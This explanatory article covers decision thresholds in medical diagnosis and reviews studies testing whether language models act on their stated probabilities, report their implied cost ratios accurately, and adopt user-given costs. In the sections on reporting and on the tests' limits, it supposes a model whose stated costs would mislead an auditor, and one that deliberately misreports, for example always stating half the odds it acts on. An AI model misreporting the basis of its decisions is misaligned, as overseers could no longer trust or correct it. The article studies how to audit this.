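# Whether language models report and adopt the preferences they are given in medical decisions

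## A diagnosis as a decision with costs

A medical diagnosis under uncertainty depends on how likely the illness is and on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose two clinicians examine the same patient and agree that the chance of a serious infection is 12 percent. The first thinks missing an infection is about ten times as bad as treating a healthy person, and starts treatment. The second thinks it is about five times as bad, and sends the patient home with advice to come back if things get worse. At 12 percent, that difference is enough to change the decision. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, describe the same kind of disagreement in emergency medicine, where protocols for stroke and sepsis deliberately tolerate false alarms to miss fewer emergencies.

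Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now give advice of this kind, usually without any instruction on how to weigh the two mistakes. Their advice still implies a weighting, because any rule that turns a probability into an action has to set a threshold, and the threshold reflects how much each mistake counts. This raises the questions of whether a model can accurately report how it weighs the mistakes, and whether a user can change the weights by writing different ones into the prompt, the text that the model receives. Both questions require some simple arithmetic from decision theory.

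### The threshold for acting

A false positive is a diagnosis of illness in a patient who is well, and a false negative misses illness in a patient who is ill. We write their costs as cFP and cFN, and assume a correct diagnosis costs nothing. These numbers form a cost function, and the cost ratio is cFN divided by cFP.

Now let p be the probability that the patient is ill. A diagnosis of illness is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost, meaning its average cost over many patients with the same p, is (1 − p) × cFP. Ruling the illness out is wrong with probability p and has an expected cost of p × cFN. The two are equal when cFP = p × (cFP + cFN), which puts the decision threshold at

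p = cFP / (cFP + cFN).

Diagnosing costs less on average than ruling out only when the probability is above this threshold. With equal costs the threshold is 0.50. It falls to one in six (0.167) at a cost ratio of 5:1 and to one in eleven (0.091) at 10:1. The threshold depends only on the ratio, so the costs of 2 and 10 that *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) uses in some of its test cases give the same 0.167 as costs of 1 and 5.

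The two clinicians fall on either side of this line. With the cost of needless treatment set at 1, treating a patient who has a 12 percent chance of infection costs 0.88 on average. Not treating costs 0.60 for the clinician whose ratio is 5:1, and 1.20 for the one whose ratio is 10:1. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) note in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* that a numerically low probability can amount to high risk if a missed case is costly enough.

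The formula also gives the cost ratio implied by a threshold. A decision maker who starts to act at probability t behaves as if the ratio were (1 − t) / t. Someone who treats at probabilities of 0.30 or higher is therefore applying a ratio of about 2.3:1, even if they would state a different one.

Missing an illness is usually the worse error in medicine, but the same rule works when a false positive is worse. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies it to donor kidneys, where the choice is whether to keep an organ in the allocation sequence or route it outside. In the paper's main results, a false negative counts half as much as a false positive, which raises the threshold to two thirds.

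Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced the threshold approach to medicine in papers published in 1975 and 1980, using benefits and harms instead of error costs. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes the classic model's net benefit B as how much better an ill patient does with treatment than without it, and its net harm H as how much worse a well patient does with treatment than without it. The threshold is 1 / (1 + B/H), which equals H / (H + B), so H corresponds to cFP and B to cFN.

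In an invented example, health is scored from 0 to 100. An ill patient ends at 90 with treatment and at 40 without it. A well patient ends at 95 with treatment and at 100 without it. Then B is 90 − 40 = 50, H is 100 − 95 = 5, and the threshold is 5/55, or 0.091, as in the 10:1 case. The ill patient who gets the right treatment still ends below 100, but that loss doesn't count as a cost of the decision because no available action would have avoided it. A correct diagnosis can therefore have a cost of zero even when the illness is serious.

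The model takes the probability of disease and the badness of the outcomes as separate inputs. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that this fails when doctors define a disease by the very event that treatment should prevent. For example, a recurrent blood clot is counted in both the probability and the harm. They also add a term for the patient's values, so that a patient who minds the harms of treatment twice as much as the consequences of the disease needs twice the probability before treatment is worthwhile. The classic model's thresholds have often looked implausible compared with what physicians do, so it is better to read the formula as a standard for decisions than as a description of how doctors make them.

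### Sensitivity, false alarms and the ROC curve

Two rates describe the errors a threshold produces across many patients. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients who receive the diagnosis, and the false-alarm rate is the share of well patients who receive it. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) calls these the true-positive and false-positive rates. Together they make up the rule's operating point. McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) told physicians that a test with a continuous scale has no single sensitivity, because the physician can move the cut-off to suit a health or financial goal.

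Some hospitals make this choice explicitly. At the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, the staff of a machine-learning programme show clinicians how a model would perform at several thresholds and let them pick one. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example with 930 cases, of which 205 have the outcome the model is meant to predict. The rates and costs below are calculated from the paper's counts.

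| Threshold | Missed cases | False alarms | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | Total cost at 1:1 | Total cost at 5:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.586 | 166 | 33 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 79% | 199 | 863 |
| 0.192 | 51 | 340 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 58% | 391 | 595 |
| 0.182 | 43 | 358 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 57% | 401 | 573 |

The model and its probabilities are the same in every row. With equal costs, the high threshold has by far the lowest total cost. At 5:1 it has by far the highest of the three, and the lowest threshold, which is close to the formula's 0.167, has the lowest. The order reverses at a cost ratio of about 2.6. Yan and colleagues also point out that the low thresholds produce around fifty alerts a month, compared with seven for the high one, and that a team that cannot respond to fifty alerts will not get the benefit of them.

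The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more illness but also raises more false alarms, which moves the operating point up and to the right. The area under the curve measures how well the probabilities rank patients. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen well one, so 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

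Costs matter when someone has to choose a point on the curve. According to Liu and colleagues, the slope of the curve at the best operating point equals cFP/cFN multiplied by the number of well patients per ill patient. The Toronto example has about 3.5 well patients for each ill one, so at 5:1 the slope should be about 0.7. Lowering the threshold is then worthwhile as long as each extra percentage point of false alarms adds at least 0.7 points of sensitivity. Going from 0.192 to 0.182 adds about 1.6 points of sensitivity per point of false alarms, so it is worthwhile at 5:1 but not at 1:1, where the required slope is 3.5.

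Two systems can therefore share an ROC curve, and so distinguish ill patients from healthy ones equally well, but still treat patients very differently because they operate at different points on it. In their triage paper, Yamin and colleagues explain much of the under-referral by ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service, in this way. The area under the curve does not show this difference because it summarizes performance across all thresholds, regardless of which one the system uses.

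### Adding the option to defer

Instead of deciding at once whether to treat, doctors often order another test or ask a colleague. Pauker and Kassirer allowed for this in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) by splitting the single threshold in two. The doctor should withhold treatment below a "testing" threshold, treat at once above a "test-treatment" threshold, and order the test only between them. Both thresholds depend on how reliable and how risky the test is, as well as on the treatment.

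Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, give language models a similar choice, with a simpler price. Their models may diagnose, rule out or defer, and deferral has one fixed cost, cdefer, whether or not the patient turns out to be ill. Deferring beats ruling out once p × cFN exceeds cdefer, and it beats diagnosing as long as (1 − p) × cFP exceeds cdefer. The best policy is therefore to

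- rule out illness when p is below cdefer / cFN,
- diagnose illness when p is above 1 − cdefer / cFP,
- defer in between.

Suppose a false positive costs 1, a false negative 5 and a deferral 0.4. Deferring is then best when the probability of illness is between 0.4/5, or 8 percent, and 1 − 0.4, or 60 percent. For a patient with a 30 percent chance of illness, a diagnosis would cost 0.70 on average, ruling out illness 1.50, and deferring 0.40. At 5 percent, ruling out illness is best, with an average cost of 0.25. At 80 percent, a diagnosis is best, with an average cost of 0.20. Without the option to defer, the threshold for a diagnosis would be 16.7 percent, so the two-action rule would have diagnosed patients in most of the range from 8 to 60 percent straight away. Deferral in this case mainly replaces hasty diagnoses, because the high cost of a missed illness had already made hasty dismissals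 rare.

As deferral gets dearer the band narrows. At a cost of 0.6 it runs from 0.12 to 0.40, and at 0.8 only from 0.16 to 0.20. It closes when the two limits meet, which happens at

cdefer = cFP × cFN / (cFP + cFN),

or 5/6 in this example, about 0.83. There is a simple reason for that number. The hardest patient to decide about is the one exactly at the old threshold of 0.167, where diagnosing and ruling out both cost 0.83 on average. For every other patient one of the two definite answers is cheaper than that. So once a deferral costs more than 0.83, no patient is uncertain enough to justify it.

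The version with equal error costs is older and is called Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper. If each error costs 1 and a deferral costs c, the rule is to defer when the probability is between c and 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses c = 0.2, which means deferring between 0.2 and 0.8. The deferral range disappears at c = 0.5, consistent with the general formula.

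A user who writes costs of 1, 5 and 0.9 into a prompt has in effect told the model never to defer, so a model that still defers has not followed the instruction, even if deferring looks prudent. Lowering the deferral cost to 0.05 makes deferral the best choice for every probability between 0.01 and 0.95, so a model that then defers on nearly every patient is doing what the user asked.

Using a single cost for deferral is a simplification. Delay can harm an ill patient much more than a well one, and *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives formulas with a separate deferral cost for each. When the two costs are equal, the formulas reduce to the two limits above. A fixed cost also has to account for everything that happens after the deferral, including the chance that the next test gives a misleading result, which the 1980 model worked out explicitly.

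### Reporting and adopting

A cost function makes the two questions about language models precise. A model reports its preferences accurately if the costs it gives when asked match the costs that best explain its decisions. It adopts a user's preferences if, when the user states a set of costs, its decisions move to the thresholds those costs imply.

A model can report its own preferences accurately but fail to adopt the ones it is given, or the reverse. For example, a model might give a ratio of 10:1 when asked and in fact diagnose from a probability of about 0.09 upward, so its report is accurate. But if a user tells it to treat both errors as equally bad and it still diagnoses from 0.09 upward, it hasn't adopted the user's preference. A second model might give a ratio of 20:1 when asked but, without instructions, diagnose only above 0.30, which corresponds to 2.3:1. Its report is far off,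 yet it correctly shifts its threshold to 0.167 when a user specifies 5:1. The second model is more useful to someone who always specifies the costs, but its answers would mislead an auditor who wants to know what a deployed system does when nobody specifies them.

This can happen because a question about costs and a request for a diagnosis are different prompts. A model can learn to answer the first from what medical writing says about missed illness, without that answer affecting its diagnoses. Following an instruction is a third ability. The model must turn a stated ratio into a cut-off and apply it to its own estimate for the patient, which it can do without any information about what it would have done without the instruction.

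A model can also adopt a preference only partly. Liu and colleagues require a cost-sensitive system to move its threshold in the right direction and by the right proportion. If a model is told to use a ratio of 10:1 and lowers its threshold from 0.50 to 0.30, the direction is right, but the new threshold corresponds to a ratio of only 2.3:1, so the model will miss patients whom the user wanted it to catch.

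Most of the direct evidence comes from one small group of researchers. Khurram Yamin, Bryan Wilder and Eric Horvitz, who work at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, co-wrote the revealed-preferences paper, the triage paper and the paper on training models. All three papers are preprints from 2026, and because they share authors, agreement among them is not independent confirmation. A study by Liu and colleagues, led from Johns Hopkins University, provides a partial outside check on whether models adopt the preferences they are given, using older and smaller models.

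Nearly every medical benchmark reports accuracy, the share of correct diagnoses, but accuracy can't show whether a model follows the cost ratio it was given. It counts a missed illness and a false alarm as equally bad, which amounts to a cost ratio of 1:1, so a model that correctly follows an instruction to use 5:1 may well become less accurate. In the Toronto example, moving from the highest threshold to the lowest reduces accuracy from 79 percent to 57 percent but cuts the total cost at 5:1 by a third. A system that never raised an alert would have an accuracy of 78 percent.

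High accuracy can be just as uninformative. If a set of cases is so clear-cut that every probability lies near 0 or 1, thresholds of 0.09 and 0.50 lead to the same decisions, and a model could get every case right even if its statements about its own costs were made up. Errors are ambiguous as well, because a missed illness may come from a probability that was too low or from a sound probability and the wrong threshold. Yamin and colleagues add in the training paper that a model's probability can shift when the prompt mentions the stakes, even though the evidence about the patient has not changed, and a score for final answers mixes that failure with a failure to apply the costs. Telling these failures apart requires the model to give a probability for each patient separately from its decision.

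## Getting a probability from the model and checking that its decisions follow it

We can't tell from a model's decisions alone how bad it considers each kind of error. Suppose a model diagnoses an infection. If it put the chance of infection at 5 percent, it acted as if a missed infection were at least 19 times as bad as a false alarm. If it put the chance at 60 percent, the same diagnosis implies only that it acted as if a missed infection were at least 0.67 times as bad.

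Observing more patients doesn't help. With two actions, the threshold rule amounts to diagnosing illness when

p / (1 − p) × cFN / cFP > 1,

where p / (1 − p) is the odds of illness. Only the product of the odds and the cost ratio matters. If one model gives every patient twice the odds that another does, but has half the cost ratio, the two make identical decisions. An observer who sees only the decisions cannot tell which model rates the risk higher and which puts more weight on missed illness.

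An analyst could use each patient's true probability instead, but that would mistake the model's factual errors for preferences. If the real risk is 10 percent, but the model estimates it at 40 percent and makes the diagnosis, the analyst would infer that the model treats a missed diagnosis as at least 9 times as bad as a false one, when 1.5 times is enough to explain the choice. Inferring the model's preferences therefore requires the probability it used, and the simplest way to get that is to ask the model.

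### Asking for the probability

In the revealed-preferences paper, Yamin and colleagues describe a patient to the model and ask for the probability that the patient has the condition. The model must answer in two lines, with a number between 0 and 1 for "No" and another for "Yes". The number for "Yes" is the elicited probability. In a separate conversation, they give the model the same description and ask first whether it can decide at all, then what it would decide if it had to. They count a "no" to the first question as a deferral.

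The probability question gives no advice on how to reason, because advice could change the number and the aim is to get the estimate the model would use without help. The question also leaves out how harmful each kind of error would be, since that has no bearing on how likely the patient is to be ill. If a model raises its estimate when told that missing an illness would be very harmful, that harm counts twice in the decision, once in the probability and again in the threshold.

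Asking for the probability and the decision in separate conversations keeps one answer from influencing the other. In a single conversation, the model might choose a decision to fit the probability it had just given, or a probability to justify the diagnosis it had just made. The answers would then agree, but their agreement would tell us little about how the model decides when nobody asks for a probability. Yamin and colleagues found that models became more decisive and deferred less when the request for a decision included the model's own earlier estimate.

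Asking for the probability and the decision in separate conversations also has a drawback, because a model that reasons afresh in the decision conversation may act on a somewhat different estimate from the one it gave earlier. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

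Another way to get a number is to read off the probability that the model assigns to "yes" as its next word. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Position Paper On Diagnostic Uncertainty Estimation from Large Language Models*, tested this for sepsis, arrhythmia and heart failure on the records of 660 hospital patients, using two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B. They also asked the models for percentages. Neither method ranked patients better than chance, with average areas under the ROC curve of 0.50 and 0.51. The next-word probabilities all fell between 0.323 and 0.337. The stated percentages were also far from the observed frequencies. For heart failure, which 11 percent of the patients had, the average gap was 0.59 for one model and 0.77 for the other.

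Gao and colleagues got better results by training a separate classifier on the models' internal representations of each patient. For sepsis, it nearly matched a conventional classifier trained on the raw records. But this method needs patients whose diagnoses are known, and the probability comes from the classifier. There is no evidence that the language model uses that probability when it decides. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which companies often withhold and which isn't needed to ask the model for a number. Both models are old, but their failure is a good reason to check a stated probability before relying on it.

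### The patients and the models

The researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft use the same four clinical domains in their tests of stated probabilities and in the revealed-preferences paper. Two come from public data:

- **Heart disease:** Electrocardiogram records from Columbia University Medical Center cover more than 100,000 patient encounters. The model has to judge whether a patient has moderate or greater structural heart disease. The descriptions draw on age, sex, ethnicity, care setting, electrocardiogram findings and signs from heart ultrasound.
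- **Diabetes:** The data come from a large telephone survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, in which people reported whether a doctor had told them they had diabetes or prediabetes. Another 21 variables describe them, including weight category, income and difficulty walking.

A specialist in paediatric medicine built the other two domains as Bayesian networks, one about fever in children and one about whether a crying infant has colic. A Bayesian network links variables by arrows and has a table for each variable of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. A program can use these tables to calculate the probability of an illness from any set of findings. The patients in both domains are simulated.

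The researchers tested two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout, and OpenAI's GPT-5 at two settings, high and minimal reasoning, which control how much the model reasons before it answers. In each domain, every model answered each question five times for each of 200 cases, giving 1,000 answers per question. Counting the two GPT-5 settings as separate models, there were four models and four domains, or 16 model-domain pairs.

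Each case also has a reference probability, used as the correct answer. For the public data, the researchers estimated it from the share of patients with the same findings who had the condition, and built Bayesian networks from these frequencies. The main text of the revealed-preferences paper gives a minimum of 300 patients per group, but its appendix gives 100. If the true share is 30 percent, the standard error is about 2.6 percentage points with 300 patients and 4.6 with 100. In the paediatric domains, the reference probability is exact because the network defines the patients, but its realism depends on one expert's judgement.

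The heart disease cases cover the range of probabilities roughly evenly. This gives the study many uncertain patients, for whom costs can change the decision, but a real clinic would see a different mix. The researchers have not yet released the paediatric networks because of data-governance restrictions, so outsiders cannot repeat half the work.

### Two tests of a stated probability

In February 2026 the same group published two tests of whether a model's decisions fit its stated probabilities. The tests assume a nearly rational decision maker, who tends to choose actions with lower expected loss but with some randomness, and they make no assumptions about what the losses are. They use only the stated probability p, the action a and the true outcome θ, which is 1 if the patient is ill and 0 otherwise, so they don't need the reference probabilities.

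The first condition is that the action carries no further information about the outcome once p is known. In symbols,

Pr(a | p, θ) = Pr(a | p).

If a model gives a group of patients the same probability of illness, but its decisions still separate the ill from the well, it must have used information that the probability left out. For example, suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30 percent chance of illness, and 30 of them are ill. The model diagnoses 40 patients and rules out illness in the other 60. If it used only the 30 percent, its choices would be random with respect to illness, and about 12 of the 40 and 18 of the 60 would be ill. If 20 of the 40 and only 10 of the 60 are ill instead, the model used more information than its stated probability reflects.

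This condition doesn't require accurate probabilities. If 60 of the 100 patients were ill, the model would have badly underestimated the risk, but it would still pass as long as illness was equally common among those it diagnosed and those it didn't. Aversion to risk can't explain a failure if the model has the same attitude to risk for all patients to whom it gives the same probability.

The second condition is that choices shift steadily towards diagnosis as p rises. With only two actions, this means that the share of patients diagnosed must never fall as p goes up. Deferral complicates matters, because its share should first rise and then fall. The test therefore gives each action a score d(a), which stands for how much better the action is for an ill patient than for a well one, and computes the average score at each level of p:

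m(p) = Σ Pr(a | p) × d(a), summed over the actions.

With the cost function from the previous section, a diagnosis scores cFP, a deferral scores 0 and ruling out illness scores −cFN. A nearly rational decision maker's average score rises with p whenever its choices change.

Since the costs are unknown, a program searches for the scores most favourable to the model. It sorts the answers into five groups, from the lowest p to the highest, and finds the scores between 0 and 1 that maximise the smallest step between neighbouring groups. If that step is positive, the choices are strictly monotone, meaning that they shift at every stage. If it is negative, no cost function fits the pattern. A model would pass even if it diagnosed the patients it rated least at risk and ruled out illness in the others, because an absurd cost function would justify those choices.

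The researchers prove that if both conditions hold, the answers could have come from a nearly rational decision maker who acts on the stated probabilities, and no further test of such data could rule this out. If either condition fails, no such decision maker could have produced the answers.

Passing the tests does not prove that the model uses the number it states, and the researchers say the tests would not rule out deliberate misreporting. For example, a model might always state half the odds it acts on. Patients with the same stated probability would still share the same underlying estimate, so the model would pass the first test. Higher stated probabilities would still go with more diagnoses, so it would also pass the second. But in a choice between two actions, an analyst who trusted the stated numbers would infer a cost ratio twice the real one.

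### How the models did

All 16 pairs failed the first test. In each, the estimated dependence between action and outcome, given the stated probability, was reliably above zero.

To find out how much information the stated probabilities left out, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict whether a patient was ill, first from p alone and then from p and the action. They measured the squared error on patients not used in training. If p had contained all the information, adding the action would not have changed the error.

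| Model | Average cut in error from adding the action | 95% interval | Domains with strictly monotone choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 High | 4.9% | 1.3 to 8.5% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | −4.8 to 15.1% | 3 of 4 |
| GPT-5 Minimal | 6.2% | −1.2 to 13.5% | 2 of 4 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1 to 24.3% | 2 of 4 |

By this measure the failures are mostly small, and the improvement is clearly above zero in only eight of the 16 pairs. Four of the eight involve heart disease, where error falls by an average of 16 percent. The average is only 2 percent for fever and nearly 8 percent for diabetes. Almost all of the diabetes average comes from Llama, whose error falls by about 30 percent, while the other three models' errors change by less than 1 percent.

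A model can fail this check without withholding information. If it reasons from scratch in each conversation, its decision comes from a second assessment of the evidence, and two imperfect assessments together contain more information than one. The same would happen if a doctor estimated a risk on Monday and chose a treatment on Tuesday without looking at Monday's note. Smolin and Wilder found that estimates vary with the reasoning before them, which makes this explanation plausible, though it probably doesn't account for all of Llama's result.

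Correcting the probabilities afterwards doesn't fix the failure. Remapping the stated values to match observed frequencies better increased the estimated dependence in most pairs. This makes sense because remapping can relabel or merge the values a model states but cannot add information they never contained.

The results were better on the second test. Choices were strictly monotone in nine of the 16 pairs. In six more, the data were consistent with choices that never moved in the wrong direction, though they did not clearly shift at every step. Only Llama on fever violated monotonicity, and only slightly.

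No model had strictly monotone choices for diabetes, possibly because a model that gives nearly every patient the same answer leaves little to measure. Yamin and colleagues report that some models almost always deferred under the baseline prompt, which asks for a decision without mentioning costs. Such a model can also come close to passing the first test, since an action that never varies carries no information about the patient. A small failure on that test is therefore reassuring only if the model makes different decisions for different patients.

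The group also tested whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. For example, a model might give a patient a 30 percent chance of heart disease. It might then put the chance of an abnormal test result at 50 percent, and the chance of disease at 60 percent if the result is abnormal and 20 percent if it is normal. Those answers imply an overall chance of 40 percent, which contradicts the original 30 percent. The language models were typically much less consistent than a statistical model trained on the reference probabilities, and those that did well on the two decision tests did not always do well on this one.

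Newer models appear to do better. Smolin and Wilder put 16 questions about each case to nine models, including two versions of GPT-5.6. They used 500 cases from each of three fields, one of which was deciding whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability or a rating, and others for decisions under various instructions. Smolin and Wilder then inferred a single hidden degree of belief for each case from all but one of the answers, and used it to predict the remaining answer.

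For the best models, one stated probability achieved more than 90 percent of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other answers combined. It did considerably worse for weak models. A version with two hidden numbers per case predicted no better than the version with one, which suggests that a single probability reasonably summarizes what these models act on. The newer study extends the evidence to other models and another disease, but it isn't an independent check because Wilder also co-wrote the February tests.

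### Whether mentioning costs changes the probability

The plain question doesn't mention costs, but a user who wants a model to apply particular costs has to state them. To see whether mentioning costs changes the probability the model reports, Yamin and colleagues repeated the probability question with a list of costs for a false positive, a false negative and a deferral. The table compares the resulting shift with the variation between repeated answers to the plain question. Both are root-mean-square averages, which give large differences extra weight. The last column shows how much the recovered cost ratio, the one that best explains the model's decisions, typically changed when the researchers used the probabilities reported with costs listed instead of those from the plain question.

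| Model | Variation on plain repetition | Shift when the question states costs | Median change in recovered cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 High | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5 Minimal | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.59 |

The first two columns may not be directly comparable. The figures for plain repetition match standard deviations in the February paper, which measure how far answers fall from their average. The shifts after costs are mentioned may instead be differences between two separate answers, which are about 1.4 times as large. If so, repetition alone would produce differences of about 0.13 for GPT-5 High and 0.16 for GPT-5 Minimal, and their shifts are no larger than that. Repetition would explain only 0.13 of the shift for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.14 for Llama, so mentioning costs does seem to have changed their answers.

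A shift of this size can change a decision. At a cost ratio of 5:1, the decision threshold is 16.7 percent. If a model gives a patient a 12 percent chance of illness when it hasn't been told the costs but 22 percent when it has, it will diagnose a patient it should have ruled out by the lower estimate. The table gives only the size of the shifts, not their direction, so it can't show whether a high cost for missed illness tends to raise probabilities.

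Llama's answers also change in response to instructions that have nothing to do with medical costs. In the February paper, the researchers told the models that their probabilities would be scored by squared error, a rule that rewards honest estimates. Llama's answers shifted by 0.22, as much as when the prompt stated costs. The other models' answers shifted about as much as they do when the same prompt is repeated. Llama may simply react to any change in the prompt.

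Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found almost no distortion in a different setting. They gave ten models questions in mathematics, science and other academic subjects, with the option to abstain, and varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 times the reward for a right one. The models' stated confidence hardly changed, but neither did their decisions. At a penalty of 10, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 91 percent, yet the models still answered nearly every question. On the hardest set of questions, with penalties of 10 or more, their decisions matched their stated confidence in only 12 to 62 percent of cases, depending on the model. Their confidence may have stayed stable because the penalties had little influence on the models.

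For the medical cases, Yamin and colleagues chose the plain probabilities for their main analysis after comparing how well each version fits the decisions that models make when a prompt states the costs. For both GPT-5 settings and DeepSeek-R1, the probabilities from the question that stated costs missed more of the relevant information than the plain ones did. For Llama, they missed slightly less. Results on steady shifts in choice were mixed. When the question stated costs, Llama did better and DeepSeek-R1 did worse on one of the three pairs of actions.

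The researchers also checked how much errors in the plain probabilities affect the recovered costs. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, which changed the probabilities by about 10 percent on average, and the recovered cost ratios under the baseline prompt moved by at most about 2.5 percent. The added noise was only around half the variation that the models show when a question is repeated, so a second check used that natural variation directly. Replacing each single answer with the average of five changed the ratios by less than 2 percent. Small changes are expected in both checks because random errors largely cancel out over many patients. A constant bias, such as always stating half the odds, would not cancel out and could pass both checks.

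## Working out which costs a model acts on

We can infer the costs a model acts on from its probability and decision for each patient. The arithmetic is simple when there are two actions and the model switches between them at a single probability, its decision threshold t. Suppose a model refers every patient to the emergency department when it estimates the chance of an emergency at 0.30 or more, and refers nobody at 0.20 or less. Its threshold lies between the two, so by the formula (1 − t) / t the model acts as if a missed emergency were between 2.3 and 4 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. If it also refers patients at 0.25, the ratio must be at least 3. Decisions about patients at 0.90 add almost no information, because nearly any plausible ratio would lead to a referral.

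In the triage paper, Yamin and colleagues use this two-action version and look for the single ratio that best explains each model's referrals. They compare a model's decisions with its own probabilities, so they don't need to know which patients were really emergencies. Cases that physicians were unsure about are therefore as useful as clear ones.

Real decisions rarely fit a single threshold exactly. A model may refer a patient at 0.22 and send another home at 0.35, or answer differently when it sees the same patient twice. The analysis therefore needs a rule that allows for some randomness. Deferral also adds a third action and a second ratio to estimate.

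### A choice rule with some randomness

The revealed-preferences paper uses the multinomial logit model, which economists commonly use to infer preferences from choices among several options. Yamin and colleagues start from the same expected losses that set the thresholds. If p is the elicited probability, these losses are (1 − p) × cFP for diagnosing illness, p × cFN for ruling it out and cdefer for deferring.

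A perfectly consistent decision maker would always choose the smallest of the three. The logit model adds a random amount to the appeal of each action, to stand for everything that affects the choice but is missing from the three costs. If the random amounts follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the probability of choosing action a is

Pr(a) = exp(−L(a) / β) / Σ exp(−L(b) / β),

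where L is the expected loss, the sum runs over all three actions b, and β is the size of the noise. This formula is the softmax rule. It makes actions with lower expected losses more likely, but leaves every action some chance.

The table shows the result for a patient with p = 0.30 when a false positive costs 1, a false negative 3 and a deferral 0.5, with β set to 1. It also shows the result when all three costs are ten times as large.

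| Action | Expected loss | Chance of being chosen | Expected loss, costs × 10 | Chance of being chosen, costs × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose illness | 0.7 | 32.9% | 7 | 11.7% |
| Rule out illness | 0.9 | 26.9% | 9 | 1.6% |
| Defer | 0.5 | 40.2% | 5 | 86.7% |

Deferring is the best action in both cases, and the cost ratios are the same, but the model chooses it much more reliably when the costs are larger.

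To estimate the costs, a program searches for the values that make the model's decisions most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. Suppose a model is given ten patients, each with p = 0.30, and it defers on four, diagnoses three and rules out illness in three. The costs of 1, 3 and 0.5 make those decisions about 5,000 times as probable as the costs of 10, 30 and 5 do. If the model had deferred on nine and diagnosed one, the larger costs would have made its decisions about 360 times as probable as the smaller costs would.

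### What the decisions can and cannot identify

Multiplying all the costs by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. Large costs and low noise therefore produce the same choices, and no amount of data can separate them. Yamin and colleagues fix β at 1 and report only two ratios, cFN/cFP and cdefer/cFP, which are enough to find the best action for any patient. In the example, deferring is best between 0.167 and 0.50, whether cFP, cFN and cdefer are 1, 3 and 0.5 or 10, 30 and 5.

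Estimating the ratios also requires patients with different levels of risk. At p = 0.30, costs of about 1.43, 4 and 0.8 produce exactly the same percentages as costs of 1, 3 and 0.5, although the cost ratio is 2.8 instead of 3. The percentages differ only at other probabilities. At p = 0.60, the first set of costs predicts a diagnosis in 51 percent of cases and the second in 46 percent, a difference small enough that it takes a fair number of patients to tell which set is right.

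Two equations that follow from the softmax rule show where the information comes from. With β at 1,

ln [Pr(defer) / Pr(rule out)] = p × cFN − cdefer,

ln [Pr(defer) / Pr(diagnose)] = (1 − p) × cFP − cdefer.

The false-negative cost determines how quickly the model moves from ruling out illness to deferring as the risk rises. The false-positive cost determines how quickly it moves from diagnosing to deferring as the risk falls. We can measure either cost only if the model gives definite answers to some patients.

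*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that the softmax rule describes how a language model actually chooses when it must answer with a single token (a word or part of one), because the model turns its internal scores into probabilities in the same way. In one test, the researchers trained an open model to have two known levels of risk aversion, one at a time. Their estimator recovered both levels from choices that were not in the training data, so this kind of estimation can detect a real preference. However, the models in the medical study give two-line answers, and some reason at length first. The paper on economic preferences leaves open whether preferences measured from single tokens stay the same when a model reasons before answering.

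Smolin and Wilder use a slightly different curve for decisions with two actions. The log-odds of acting rise linearly with the log-odds of illness instead of with p itself, and the threshold is the point at which the model is equally likely to act or not. A more flexible curve didn't detectably improve their predictions. The weaker models' rate of acting rose only loosely with the inferred probability of illness, while the strongest models came close to switching at a threshold. A cost ratio summarizes a model's choices better when the model switches sharply.

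### How well the recovered costs fit

Yamin and colleagues then test how often the recovered costs explain a model's individual decisions. For each patient, they work out the best action given those costs and the elicited probability, and check whether the model took it. The consistency score is the percentage of matches. The scores under the baseline prompt were as follows.

| Model | Heart disease | Infant crying | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
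|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Minimal | 82.7% | 77.1% | 70.4% | 98.6% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5 High | 84.3% | 60.8% | 73.3% | 80.0% | 74.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.5% | 62.5% | 61.1% | 93.4% | 73.1% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 49.5% | 60.3% | 60.1% | 75.2% | 61.3% |

A model that picked among the three actions at random would match the predicted action about a third of the time, so the recovered costs predict the models' choices better than chance. Only Llama on heart disease falls below 60 percent. But at 60 percent, the recovered costs still predict the wrong action for two patients in five.

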